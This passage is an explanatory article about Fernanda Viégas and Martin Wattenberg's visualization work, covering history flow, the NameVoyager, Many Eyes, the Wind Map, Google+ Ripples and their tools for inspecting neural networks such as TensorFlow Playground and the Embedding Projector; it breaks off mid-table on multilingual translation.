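# Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg before Google PAIR: Many Eyes, the Wind Map and the Big Picture group

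## Who Viégas and Wattenberg are, and how they came to Google

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg are computer scientists at Harvard who visualize large data sets, mostly in interactive charts, maps and diagrams. They have worked together since 2003, first at IBM, then briefly at their own studio, and from 2010 at Google. They are also artists, and the Museum of Modern Art in New York owns their Wind Map, an animated map of the winds over the United States.

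PAIR, short for People + AI Research, is a Google initiative that studies how people interact with AI systems and how to design those systems with people in mind. Viégas and Wattenberg founded it in July 2017 with Jess Holbrook, a user experience researcher at the company, according to Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*. Viégas and Wattenberg had by then worked together for fourteen years, and much of their work was for people with no training in statistics.

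### Two routes into visualization

Wattenberg earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 1996, with a thesis on dynamical systems (the study of how things change over time under a fixed rule). He then went to New York to work on SmartMoney.com, a personal-finance site that Dow Jones and Hearst owned jointly. In 1998 he made the Map of the Market there, which showed the price movements of hundreds of companies on one screen. It was a treemap, a diagram that fills a rectangle with smaller rectangles, each sized by the quantity it represents, and it was the first to appear on the web. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Jeff Heer, Martin Wattenberg, and Fernanda Viégas*, he recalls that reporters at SmartMoney got hooked on the map before any reader saw it, and that he came to rely on it himself. He moved to IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2002.

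Viégas grew up in Rio de Janeiro and studied graphic design and art history at the University of Kansas. She told ACM Queue that she had never heard the term "visualization" before she reached the MIT Media Lab. Chat rooms then mostly showed their users as avatars, and she wondered whether graphics could show the pattern of a conversation instead. Chat Circles, which she built with her supervisor Judith Donath and published in 1999, let users follow the conversations nearest to them on the screen and kept a visual record that showed the rhythm of past chats. She later visualized people's email archives, some covering years of messages. She finished her doctorate in 2005 and joined IBM's Visual Communication Lab. Wattenberg had founded the lab and, according to his *About Me*, managed it from 2005 to 2010.

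### History flow

The two had already been collaborating for two years. In 2003, after a couple of months of meeting over lunch and coffee to look for data worth studying, they settled on Wikipedia. It kept every past version of every page, and hardly anyone had studied it. Reading those versions as text was impractical. By August 2003 the entry on Microsoft had 198 versions, totaling 6.2 megabytes. Wikipedia's own comparison tool handled only two versions at a time and could mark a long paragraph as deleted because someone had changed a comma.

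Their answer was a diagram they called history flow. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave explain it with an imaginary document in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, a paper for the CHI 2004 conference on human-computer interaction. Each version of the document becomes a vertical line whose length reflects the length of the text. Each stretch of the line takes the colour assigned to the person who first wrote that passage. The lines stand side by side, with the oldest on the left. The program then finds sentences that stay the same from one version to the next and joins the matching stretches with a shaded band. If Mary writes a page and Suzanne adds to the end of it, Mary's band runs straight across and a new one in Suzanne's colour starts below it. If Andrew then cuts some of Mary's text, that part of her band stops. Text that lasts appears as a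 long stripe, and insertions and deletions appear as breaks.

The user can space the lines evenly or by date. With even spacing, the history of the article on abortion shows black gaps where somebody deleted the page's contents. These gaps disappear when the lines are spaced by date, because other editors restored the page so quickly that the intervals are too thin to see.

Viégas and colleagues looked through more than 70 page histories by eye and kept finding this pattern, so they set out to measure it. Their data covered all of Wikipedia as of May 2003, which had 130,596 articles averaging 5.7 versions each. Vandalism has no precise definition that a computer can apply, so they looked for "mass deletions", which they defined as versions at least 90% smaller than the page's previous largest size, excluding redirects to other pages and edits by administrators. Many of these turned out to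 be well-meant. To isolate plainly malicious ones, they selected the mass deletions whose remaining text contained one particular obscenity, which left 47. Then they measured how long each version stayed on the site.

| Kind of version | Number | Mean time on site | Median time on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All content | 618,502 | 22.3 days | 90.4 minutes |
| Mass deletions | 3,574 | 7.7 days | 2.8 minutes |
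| Obscene mass deletions | 47 | 1.8 days | 1.7 minutes |

On Wikipedia in 2003, half of the mass deletions were repaired within three minutes, but the average one lasted more than a week. Most of the damage disappeared almost at once, while a minority of cases lasted long enough to raise the mean to several thousand times the median. The median alone therefore makes Wikipedia seem safer than it was.

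The test covered emptied pages, which are about the easiest kind of damage to notice. The paper describes other kinds, such as a Windows 98 "readme" file pasted into the article on chemistry, but it gives no repair times for them, and the count would have missed a plausible false date. The paper's broader statement that the community "rapidly and effectively repairs most damage" therefore goes further than its table supports. Wattenberg's *History Flow*, a later page about the project, reports that his own lab and researchers at PARC, the Palo Alto research centre, both replicated the narrower result on emptied pages.

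The diagrams also revealed things nobody had been looking for. A zigzag in the history of the chocolate article came from two users fighting over whether a kind of chocolate sculpture called "coulage" existed. They reverted each other for 12 consecutive versions before the paragraph disappeared for good. The designers also saw immediately that editors hardly ever moved text. They had expected paragraphs to change places all the time, which would have filled the picture with crossing bands.

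### Baby names and social data analysis

History flow was a tool for researchers. In February 2005 Wattenberg's wife, Laura Wattenberg, published *The Baby Name Wizard*, a guide to American names, and he put an interactive chart, the NameVoyager, on the web to promote it. The chart turned his attention towards the general public.

The chart covers about 6,000 names, taken from the US Social Security Administration's lists of the 1,000 most popular boys' and girls' names in each decade since 1900. Each name is a stripe, pink for girls and blue for boys, that runs from left to right through time. The stripes are stacked on top of one another, and a stripe's thickness at any date shows how many babies per million received the name. As the user types, the chart redraws at each letter to show only the names that begin that way. Typing O shows a graph that is thick at both ends of the twentieth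 century and thin in the middle. Typing LAT brings up a cluster from the 1970s: LaToya, LaTanya, LaTisha.

The site drew more than 500,000 visits in two weeks without advertising. In *Baby Names, Visualization, and Social Data Analysis*, presented at the InfoVis conference in 2005, Wattenberg was more interested in how visitors used it. Many had no interest in babies, and one said they disliked children. They analysed thousands of time series for fun, making a game of discussing the chart on blogs and forums. On one blog, someone challenged the others to find a name that was popular around 1900, fell out of fashion and came back. A second person offered Grace, which ranked 18th in the 1900s and 13th in 2003 but fell into the 200s and 300s in between. A third added Porter and Caroline, then asked which initial letter had declined most steadily.

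Wattenberg named this "social data analysis", in which many people explore the same data, build on one another's findings, and get both ideas and motivation from one another. An analyst working alone has a task, filters the data until the chart gives the answer, and stops, and a good tool gets them there quickly. In social data analysis, the question may well come from a stranger, and people value a discovery partly because they can show it off. People also start from different places (nearly everyone types their own name first), so the group may cover far more of the data than any member would.

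If that is right, a designer should care about things a solitary user would barely notice. Wattenberg proposed that people need common ground, such as a shared sense of what an Ethel or a Heather is like, along with a personal way into the data. Onlookers should be able to follow what the person at the keyboard is doing, and the NameVoyager's large typed letters and smooth animation made this easy. It should also be easy to direct someone else to an exact view. With the NameVoyager, "take a look at K" was enough, but a more complicated chart would need something like a link that records its settings.

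Wattenberg acknowledges that the evidence for all this is thin. Only the most enthusiastic users post comments, and he tested none of the design principles by experiment. Names are also an unusually easy subject to interest people in, since everybody has one and has opinions about other people's. In 2005, nobody knew whether the public would play with a table of government spending in the same way.

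Viégas had meanwhile reached a similar view through her work with private email archives. She had promised the people who lent her their archives that she would publish nothing without their consent, but they sent screenshots of the pictures to friends and family, and brought people over to see where old love affairs had begun and ended. When she and Wattenberg compared notes at IBM, they chose the social use of visualization as their next subject, which led to Many Eyes, a public site for making and discussing charts. The NameVoyager eventually shut down, but the Wattenbergs have since released a successor, according to FlowingData's *NameGrapher to explore past baby name trends* (2022).

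### From IBM to Google and Harvard

In April 2010 Viégas and Wattenberg left IBM to start Flowing Media, a studio in Cambridge that would make visualizations for media companies and consumers. In *Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg Start a New Company*, Tunkelang (2010) reported that they were looking for anyone with "interesting data" who wanted help bringing it to life. Four months later Google hired them to lead a data visualization group called Big Picture, also in Cambridge.

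They have since become professors at Harvard. The university's engineering school, SEAS, announced in November 2020, in *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, that Wattenberg would start in autumn 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022, and that they would stop managing PAIR day to day but still help set its direction. As of early 2026 they run Harvard's Insight + Interaction Lab together, and Wattenberg is a part-time member of PAIR, which is now part of Google DeepMind, according to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for research on the internet. Viégas holds a second chair at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute and is a Principal Scientist at Google, according to the center's *Fernanda Viégas*.

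### The Big Picture group

The group became part of Google Brain, a machine-learning research team, and later of PAIR. Its stated aim, on Google's *Big Picture Group* page, was to find out how visualization can make complex data "accessible, useful, and even fun". Much of its work went straight into Google products or onto public web pages. Examples include Music Timeline, the Digital Attack Map and the project its makers documented best, Google+ Ripples, which was a feature of Google's social network.

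Ripples showed how a post had spread. It became available to users in the United States in October 2011. An international version, released in March 2012, could track every public post containing a given web link. Suppose Anna posts a video, Ben shares her post, and two of Ben's readers share it from him. Anna gets a large circle with Ben's circle inside it, and the two readers get small circles inside Ben's. A curved arrow leads to Ben's circle. The more sharing a person sets off, the bigger that person's circle.

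Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues tried several designs that failed before this one, as they describe in *Google+ Ripples*, a paper for the WWW 2013 conference. They first laid the posts out along a time axis, but most sharing happens in an early burst, so the dots piled up at one end. Then they tried rectangular treemaps like the Map of the Market. These used the space well but didn't look like something spreading, and arrows drawn over them made an unreadable mess. They settled on circles, which pack badly. That is normally a fault, but here the gaps left room for the arrows.

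The finished pictures had recognisable shapes. A Valentine's Day message from the singer Selena Gomez spread widely but not deeply, because many fans shared it but almost nobody reshared it from them. An advertisement for the Dollar Shave Club was passed along chains of up to eight people. Ripples used only public posts, which protected privacy but meant that nobody could see everywhere a post had spread.

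Early reactions to Ripples praised its looks, though some questioned its purpose. A year after the launch, the team searched the web for "google plus ripples", read the first 100 results and found 17 detailed accounts written more than a month after the launch. Fifteen described business uses, all favourably. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that a feature built for every Google+ user found its lasting audience among people who analysed social media for a living.

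The group's list also includes tools for looking into machine-learning systems. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets those numbers. The model makes a prediction about an example, a procedure measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and this repeats over a great many examples. A classifier is a model that sorts things into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training changes the weights, and a large network has so many that reading them one by one explains very little about what the network does.

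## Making visualization work for a mass audience: Many Eyes and the Wind Map

Viégas and Wattenberg wanted visualization to reach more people, whereas researchers who talk about scaling it usually mean drawing more data, such as bigger networks or databases with billions of rows. "Our agenda is to scale the audience, not the data", they wrote in March 2007, in an article that Jacobs (2007) quoted on a site for social-science data specialists. They tried this in two very different ways. Many Eyes, which IBM opened to the public on 23 January 2007, let anyone make a chart and discuss it with strangers, while the Wind Map of 2012 showed everyone the same picture.

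### How Many Eyes worked

In 2007 a blogger who could not program had no practical way to publish an interactive chart. Commercial tools such as Tableau and Spotfire needed installation and training, and none of them published easily to the open web. Even when a chart was online, readers had trouble pointing one another to the interesting part. Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues (2007) add in *Many Eyes* that many visitors would arrive by a link from another site, with no training, and leave for good if they did not understand what they saw. This ruled out most of the data formats that programmers like. When the team asked a professor who taught introductory statistics whether the site should accept files in XML, a common format for structured data, the professor asked what XML was.

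Many Eyes used plain tables. Someone with a spreadsheet of cars, with columns for model, weight, miles per gallon and price, could copy the cells and paste them into a box on a web page. The program split the text into columns and guessed whether each one held words or numbers, allowing for currency signs and for both American and European number punctuation. Users could correct a wrong guess. They had to give the table a title, and the form encouraged them to name a source and label the units.

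Next they choose a type of chart. The programmer of each type had written a list of slots for it, and each slot accepted only one kind of column. A scatterplot, which draws one dot for each item, had four:

| Slot | Kind of column | Required? | Car example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Numbers | Yes | Weight |
| Vertical axis | Numbers | Yes | Miles per gallon |
| Label | Text | Yes | Model |
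| Dot size | Numbers | No | Price |

The columns and the slots both had types, so the program could offer weight, mileage and price for the axes and leave out the model names. It put these choices in menus under the finished chart, so a later reader could replace weight with price without uploading anything.

Part of the team's work was guessing what people expected. When test users labelled a bar chart of basketball players' salaries by position, they wanted one bar per position, usually showing the average. In a pie chart they wanted the sum for each position, and in a scatterplot they wanted each player shown separately. So the team gave each chart type its own default.

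Each saved chart had its own page, with a fixed web address and space for comments. Commenters could attach a snapshot, which stored the chart's current settings under a new address. A small picture appeared beside the comment, and clicking it returned the chart to the view the commenter had seen. Wattenberg had called for this kind of link in 2005. Readers could also highlight particular dots or bars.

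Xconomy's *Numbers Game*, an article from the site's first year, gives an example of how this was supposed to work. Somebody uploaded data on US federal spending from 1962 to 2004. A visitor isolated a huge spike in "deposit insurance" between 1987 and 1992 and asked what had caused it. Within days, others replied that it was probably the bailout of the savings and loan banks.

Conversations like that one explain why Many Eyes at first didn't let anyone edit a data set after uploading it, a rule that users disliked. If the owner of the spending table had changed the 1989 figure, the charts and comments that relied on the old one could have become wrong without anybody noticing. But users kept asking for an editing feature, and some kept uploading new versions of a file as they found mistakes. The team eventually relented, and in October 2007 *Dear Many Eyes* (Nathan, 2007) mentioned that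 editing had recently been added. Nathan admired the site, especially its snapshots, but complained that it did too little to check the data and that pasting was a risky way to move a large table, since a user could easily miss some rows.

The team also hesitated to require registration, because it puts people off and they wanted to reach a broad audience. They still required it for uploads, because they wanted a slight obstacle to frivolous or malicious data and needed uploaders to agree to legal terms. A lasting username also gave each person a page listing all their contributions, through which other users could get to know them.

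### What the first users did

During its first two months the site had about 100,000 visits and 1,463 people registered. They uploaded roughly 2,100 data sets, made 1,700 visualizations and wrote about 450 comments. Of the registered users, 625 uploaded data and 425 made a visualization, but only 113, or about one in thirteen, left a comment.

Those comments did not necessarily amount to analysis. EagerEyes' *Swivel vs. Many Eyes*, a review of the site alongside a commercial rival, asked whether the social model made sense for data. The team could compare the site with sense.us, an earlier prototype that Viégas and Wattenberg had worked on with Jeffrey Heer. It let people annotate and discuss charts of US census data on a company's internal network, but they could not add their own data.

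Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues made the comparison in *Harry Potter and the meat-filled freezer* (2008), a study of the early use of Many Eyes. Two researchers labelled 92 comments, a quarter of those from outside the lab, with the scheme already used on sense.us. A comment could have more than one label.

| Comment included | sense.us | Many Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| An observation about the data | 80.6% | 46.3% |
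| A question | 38.1% | 15.8% |
| A hypothesis | 35.5% | 11.6% |
| Socializing or joking | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Agreement with another comment | 1.5% | 13.7% |

People still analyzed data on Many Eyes, which was open to anyone on the web, but much less than they had on sense.us. Viégas and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, many sense.us users were academically inclined and already knew each other, whereas strangers spend some of their time being polite. Second, the experimenters had picked the census data on sense.us because it was worth studying, but nobody vetted what people put on Many Eyes. For example, one word cloud, which sizes words by how often they occur, showed the meat in a man's freezer.

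Some people used Many Eyes for serious work. A doctoral student in linguistics uploaded 43 data sets on the formality of corporate blogs for a thesis, and a scatterplot of carbon dioxide and temperature over 420,000 years drew 20 comments. A chart of multiple births exposed an absurd figure for American mothers in their fifties in data from government health statisticians. Other people tracked their diets or mapped the countries they had visited. About one data set in eight had disguised labels, such as "District A", so some people evidently wanted the charting tools without the public discussion.

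The study's title comes partly from a game. A user charted the fifty most popular books on LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their own books, and named the chart "Harry Potter is Freaking Popular". Someone highlighted the books he had read, and fourteen others did the same. The game is an example of people playing with data, though one of the study's authors started it.

The biggest early success came from a user, without help from the lab. Two days after the launch, the user drew a network of the names that occur together in verses of the New Testament and wrote about it on a Christian blog. The post attracted more than a hundred comments and references, and over 200 links. Others then charted more of the Bible. Jesus was the largest dot, in the middle, as most readers of that blog would have expected. Viégas and colleagues had expected people to share discoveries, and concluded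 that a fact may not have to be new to be worth communicating. That seems right, but it also weakens the link between social activity and analysis, because people were sharing something they already knew.

Almost all of that discussion took place on other sites. Wattenberg told Xconomy that the team had expected to create a conversation on Many Eyes but had come to feel that being part of a larger web community was enough. Danis, Viégas and colleagues (2008) reached the same view in a study of the site's users, who often collaborated and talked elsewhere, "leaving no traces on Many Eyes itself".

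Viégas and colleagues found 36 blog posts by people who had charted their own data. They classed 12 as journalism, meaning that they were written to convey a particular fact, and 10 as analysis. Safari Books Online's *Case Study*, a book chapter by Viégas and Wattenberg, describes several political uses. The investigative newsroom ProPublica put a treemap of the 2009 federal stimulus bill on its own site. Jon Udell, a blogger in Keene, New Hampshire, charted local crime figures to check rumours of a crime wave, and decided that the figures did not support them. His readers discussed doing the same for their own towns.

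People sometimes replied to one chart by posting another. Wattenberg posted a word tree of Attorney General Alberto Gonzales's 2007 testimony to Congress about the firing of US attorneys. The tree, a diagram of the phrases that follow a chosen word, showed how often "I don't" led to "recall". Within 90 minutes someone had posted a similar tree of Bill Clinton's testimony in the Lewinsky scandal.

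### Six years of accounts

By the end of 2012, 46,048 users had published at least one data set or visualization on Many Eyes. They had uploaded 358,880 data sets and made 149,395 visualizations, about 40% of which visualized text. Half of the data sets had 50 rows or fewer, which suits a project aimed at a large audience.

Few of these people stayed. Of those who made visualizations, 52% made exactly one. In an average quarter during the first three years, 17% of the people publishing visualizations had done so in an earlier quarter. On Tableau Public, a free service that opened in 2010, the figure was 31%. The gap is large, though Tableau Public users may have been more committed from the start because they had to install a desktop program first.

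The figures on sharing are worse for the idea behind the site, since only 6% of data sets were ever used by more than one author. The number of data sets uploaded per visualization also rose, from about 1.2 in the first quarter of 2007 to 3.2 in the last quarter of 2012. Each visualization drew on a single data set, so more than half of the data sets cannot have had a saved chart. Many of the later uploads were duplicates, either because an upload had gone wrong or because the user did not know the data was already there.

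These numbers count only publishing, but much social data analysis involves publishing nothing. The visitor who noticed the deposit-insurance spike and the people who replied only had to comment on someone else's chart, which would not have added to the count of reused data. The New Testament network would count for just as little in these numbers if its maker had never come back. Users also made more than 13,000 visualizations without logging in, and some of these users may have been regulars.

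The 2008 study has the opposite weakness, because its cases show what could happen around a chart but give little indication of how often it did. The site's creators chose the cases from its first few months, when Many Eyes was new and getting press attention, and the bloggers in the sample were by definition keen to talk about their charts. Viégas and colleagues warn that some of the activity might be "exuberant testing" and fade.

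The two sets of evidence still fit together fairly well. Many Eyes gave tens of thousands of people a way to make charts and gave some existing communities something to discuss, but it mostly failed as a place where strangers would pool their data and analyze it together. The evidence on outside discussion comes from the early years, so it doesn't show whether blogs later made up for that failure.

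Darrow (2015), in *IBM is shutting Many Eyes data visualization service*, reports that the site "went dark" in 2009, when its first funding ended, and that IBM's Business Analytics group revived it in 2013. It cannot have closed to the public in between, since people kept opening accounts and publishing charts through 2012. The 2013 version had a new design, new chart types and a new address. IBM then announced that it would shut the site on 12 June 2015, and Darrow could not reach the company for an explanation. Wattenberg writes on his page about *Many Eyes* that its ideas live on in many other products. The charts, which bloggers had linked to at fixed addresses, were available only as long as IBM ran the servers.

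### The Wind Map

Viégas and Wattenberg released the Wind Map on their own site, hint.fm, in 2012, while they were leading the Big Picture group at Google. Talking Points Memo's *Amazing Wind Map Shows America's Wind Resources In Real-Time* quotes the note beneath the map, which calls it "a personal art project, not associated with any company". The map shows the mainland United States covered in fine moving lines, brighter where the wind is faster.

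The Wind Map uses near-term forecasts, revised hourly, from the National Digital Forecast Database, a US government service. Calling the map "real-time" is therefore slightly generous, because it shows roughly what forecasters expect the wind to be doing now rather than actual measurements.

A wind forecast of this kind can be stored as a grid of points, each with the wind's eastward speed, *u*, and northward speed, *v*. Together they make a vector, which has a direction and a length. Programs commonly animate such a grid by scattering thousands of invisible particles over the map and repeating four steps many times a second.

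1. **Find the wind at the particle.** A particle usually lies between grid points, so the program blends the winds at the four corners of its grid square. If the particle is a fraction *a* of the way from west to east and *b* of the way from south to north, then *u* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*u*(SW) + *a*(1 − *b*)*u*(SE) + (1 − *a*)*b* *u*(NW) + *ab* *u*(NE). The nearest corner counts most, and in the exact middle the result is a plain average. The same formula gives *v*.
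2. **Move it.** The particle goes from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *ku*, *y* + *kv*), where *k* is a small number that sets the pace of the animation. Stronger winds push it further.
3. **Draw and fade.** The program draws a short line from the old position to the new one, having first dimmed everything already on the screen a little. Recent lines are bright and older ones sink into the background, which gives each particle a tail.
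4. **Restart it.** After a set time, or when it leaves the map, the particle begins again at a random place. Without this step particles would pile up where winds meet and leave bare patches where they spread apart.

The motion in the animation is partly artificial, though it looks like a film of moving air. A steady wind of 20 miles an hour would take nearly six days to cross the country, so an animation has to speed it up enormously for anyone to see it move. The forecast also stays the same between updates, so a particle follows the winds of a single moment, whereas real air would meet different winds as it travelled.

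A conventional wind map might use arrows for direction and colour for speed, and the reader has to decode both. The Wind Map shows direction through motion and speed through brightness, so it doesn't need colour. The Society Pages, a sociology site, judged that it would be nearly impossible to look at the map without noticing geographical patterns. The method is less good for detail, because people are poor at judging exact amounts from shades of grey. The map's text directed anyone who wanted more detail to traditional maps of wind and temperature.

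Viégas and Wattenberg had asked people not to use the Wind Map to fly a plane, sail a boat or fight wildfires, but people still turned to it in bad weather. On 29 October 2012, as Hurricane Sandy reached the east coast, Boing Boing's *Wind map shows Sandy's gusts* (2012) recommended it as "dramatic stuff", while noting that it was basically an art project with no guarantee of scientific accuracy. Panbo's *Hint.fm Wind Map, genius!*, written for boat owners, raised the question of how this style of presentation might benefit boaters. The Museum of Modern Art's *Watching the Wind* (2013) focused more on the drawing, comparing its lines to those of a Renaissance portrait.

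The Wind Map avoided most of the problems of Many Eyes because its visitors only had to look. Visitors to Many Eyes needed some data, or at least a question about someone else's, to make a chart, and many had only one chart they wanted to make. The Wind Map also gave people a reason to come back, because the weather changed. But Viégas and Wattenberg chose the subject, the data and the way of drawing it, and viewers could add nothing, so the Wind Map offered a mass audience for visualization without any of the social data analysis.

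Other programmers adopted the idea. Dempsey's *Earth Wind Map* describes how Cameron Beccario took it "one step further" with a map named earth, which covers the whole globe, uses data from the US government's Global Forecast System and updates every three hours. Beccario built on Viégas and Wattenberg's work much as they had hoped Many Eyes users would build on each other's, but had to write a new program to do it.

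## Making neural networks visible: Big Picture's tools for machine learning

At Google, Viégas and Wattenberg found a new audience in the machine learning engineers around them, who often could not tell why a model they had trained behaved as it did. In April 2016 they gave a keynote titled "Seeing Machines Think", according to Google's list of the group's talks. Their tools for these engineers show a model's structure, its behaviour as it trains, or its internal representations, which are the lists of numbers it uses to encode its inputs.

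*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that Google used to estimate the chance that someone would click on an advertisement. Wattenberg was one of the paper's sixteen authors. The model had billions of coefficients but only one layer, so it was not a deep network, and the paper has one short section on visualization.

A change to the model can improve its predictions slightly overall while making them worse in one country or for one kind of search, and there are hundreds of sensible ways to divide the data. The team therefore built GridViz, an interactive table with a row for each version of the model and a column for each slice of the data. The colour of a cell shows how a version compares with a baseline, and a wider column can mark a slice with more ad views, which helps engineers spot the problems that matter most. McMahan and colleagues say GridViz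 dramatically improved their understanding of the model's performance, but they give no example of a problem it uncovered. Engineers who wanted to know how a model produced its predictions needed another tool, because GridViz showed only how good the predictions were.

### The structure of a model

TensorFlow, the machine-learning software that Google released in 2015, represents a model as a dataflow graph. Each node is an operation, such as a multiplication, and each link is an array of numbers passed between operations. The programmer's code generates this graph. Three lines of code that fill a table of weights with zeros and log its values produce five nodes. Standard graph-drawing programs turn even a beginner's example into a tangle.

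The TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, which Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues (2017) present in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, rearranges the graph before drawing it. It first pulls out constants and logging operations. Each connects to only one other operation, so pulling it out breaks no path through the rest of the graph.

Next it groups operations by name. Programmers can give TensorFlow operations names that work like file paths, so "weights/Assign" and "weights/read" both go into a box labelled "weights". That box can sit inside a larger one for a whole layer, and users open only the boxes they care about. All the connections between two boxes become a single line. This lets the program lay out the inside of each box separately and keep the rest of the picture stable when a box opens. The program also highlights boxes with the same internal structure,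 which makes repeated layers easy to spot.

One bad tangle remains because training requires operations that compute gradients (how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly), and these connect to every layer, as do the operations that save the model. The program looks for nodes with very many incoming connections at the end of the graph, or very many outgoing ones at the start, and moves them to the right of the main diagram. Small icons mark where the missing lines would attach. The diagram is readable partly because it leaves out connections that matter, though users can put any node back.

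Wongsuphasawat and colleagues gathered feedback from a questionnaire inside Google, a mailing list and public articles. One user liked being able to check a model built from layers of functions and settings: "it's good to verify that we got what we intended". Others put screenshots into tutorials and questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. Many kept renaming their operations until the picture matched their idea of the model. Renaming makes sense for someone explaining a model to a colleague, but it means the boxes show what the programmer believes, and only the lines between them are independent evidence of what the code does. The feedback shows that people found uses for the tool, but finding out whether it helped them catch more mistakes would require a comparison with people working without it.

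Li and Jin (2024), in *Model Explorer*, report that large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, often overwhelm conventional graph viewers. Their Google tool takes its nested boxes from the Graph Visualizer but computes a box's layout only when a user opens it. It can smoothly display a graph with 50,000 nodes.

### Watching a network train

TensorFlow Playground is a web page where anyone can train a tiny neural network without writing code. The data are blue and orange dots on a square, and the network has to predict a dot's colour from its horizontal position *x*₁ and vertical position *x*₂. Curves between the units show the weights, with thicker curves for larger weights. Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) write in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* that the new idea was to put a small heat map inside every unit, showing that unit's output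 for every position on the square.

One data set is a disc of dots in one colour surrounded by a ring of dots in the other. If the user removes all the hidden layers, those between the inputs and the output, the output depends only on *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, where training sets *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*. The boundary between the two colours is then the straight line where this sum is zero. No straight line can separate the disc from the ring, so the network gets many dots wrong however long it trains.

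Now the user adds a hidden layer of three units and selects ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit has its own straight line across the square. Its output is zero on one side of the line and rises steadily with distance on the other. If all three lines pass through the centre and the units rise in directions 120 degrees apart, the sum of their outputs is zero at the centre and grows in every direction. A cut-off on the sum then gives a closed boundary, in this case a regular hexagon that fits in the gap between the disc and the ring. Two units are not enough, because there is always some direction in which neither rises. Training starts from random weights and may end up with a lopsided version of this boundary, or occasionally get stuck, but the heat maps show the user which has happened.

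A network can also succeed without a hidden layer if it uses *x*₁² and *x*₂², which the Playground offers as extra inputs. If they get equal weights, the boundary becomes *x*₁² + *x*₂² = *r*², a circle. The classifier is as simple as before, but a person has supplied the curved shape that the hidden units would otherwise have to build.

The browser's address changes with every setting, so a teacher can prepare a network and send students a link to it. Smilkov and colleagues cite Many Eyes for this feature and call it "invaluable" in their own teaching. They also describe audiences laughing and gasping as a network failed on the hardest data set, a pair of interleaved spirals. On Reddit, people competed to classify the spirals and posted screenshots of their solutions, much as bloggers had challenged one another over baby names. Google added the Playground to its internal machine-learning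 course, which it later opened to the public, according to *GAN Lab* (2018). This is evidence that people enjoyed the Playground and that teachers wanted it, but Smilkov and colleagues did not test whether it improved users' understanding of neural networks.

In 2025, *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* adapted the Playground's approach to quantum computing. But the heat maps depend on the network having only two inputs. A network that classifies photographs may take in more than 100,000 numbers, so nobody can draw its response to every possible photograph.

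### Maps of embeddings

Larger networks require a different kind of visualization because they may represent each word or image by an embedding of several hundred numbers, which is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. The group's Embedding Projector reduces this space to two or three dimensions and lets the user rotate the result, search it and click on points.

In *Embedding Projector* (2016), Smilkov, Reif and colleagues describe informal interviews with Google engineers and researchers about what they wanted from such a tool. Many wanted to check a point's nearest neighbours. Someone building a music recommender, for example, would hope to find "Whole Lotta Love" near "Stairway to Heaven" but not near "Let It Go". Others looked for large clusters or for meaningful directions, such as the one from "man" to "woman".

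The team knew of no existing tool for finding directions, so they built one. The user types two searches, and the program finds the average position of the points that match each. It then arranges all the points along the line from one average to the other. In a collection of short email replies, the tool showed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in a full stop and phrases ending in an exclamation mark.

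To flatten the data, users can choose principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the points vary most, or t-SNE, which mainly keeps close neighbours together. The t-SNE maps are often more striking but easier to misread. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) wrote *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* to prevent the most common mistakes.

A t-SNE user has to set a number called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. For each point *i*, the program gives every other point *j* a probability that falls with distance:

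*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), with the sum over every point *k* other than *i*

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points, and σᵢ is a width that the program sets separately for each point so that 2 to the power *H* equals the chosen perplexity, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j* | *i*) log₂ *p*(*j* | *i*). If 30 neighbours shared the probability equally and no other point had any, the perplexity would be 30. The program then moves the points on the flat map until closeness there matches these probabilities as well as possible.

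The separate widths explain why the size of a cluster on the map means nothing. If every distance inside a cluster grows tenfold, the program makes each σᵢ ten times larger too, to keep the perplexity constant. The fractions in the formula then stay the same, so the probabilities do too, and the map doesn't show the change. When Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson tried two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, the two came out about the same size on the map.

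Distances between clusters are unreliable too. The probabilities linking two distant clusters are practically zero, and they remain so if the gap doubles. In one of the article's examples, three clusters have 50 points each, and one pair is five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this correctly, while lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested showed the spacing correctly. Random noise also produced dramatic clumps at a perplexity of 2.

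Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson still recommend t-SNE, as long as people compare maps at several perplexities and run each until it is stable. Others have been more cautious. *Embedding Comparator* (2019), which presents a tool for comparing two embeddings, cites their article to explain why the tool uses PCA by default.

### The interlingua picture

The group had a chance to apply this advice the same year, when Viégas and Wattenberg helped study a network that translated between several languages. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe the work in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. They trained a single network on several language pairs, changing an ordinary design only by adding a marker to each sentence to indicate the target language. The network could then translate between languages that were never paired in its training data, which researchers call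 zero-shot translation. The team scored its Portuguese-to-Spanish translations with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Trained directly on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.50 |
| Through English, with two separate networks | 30.91 |
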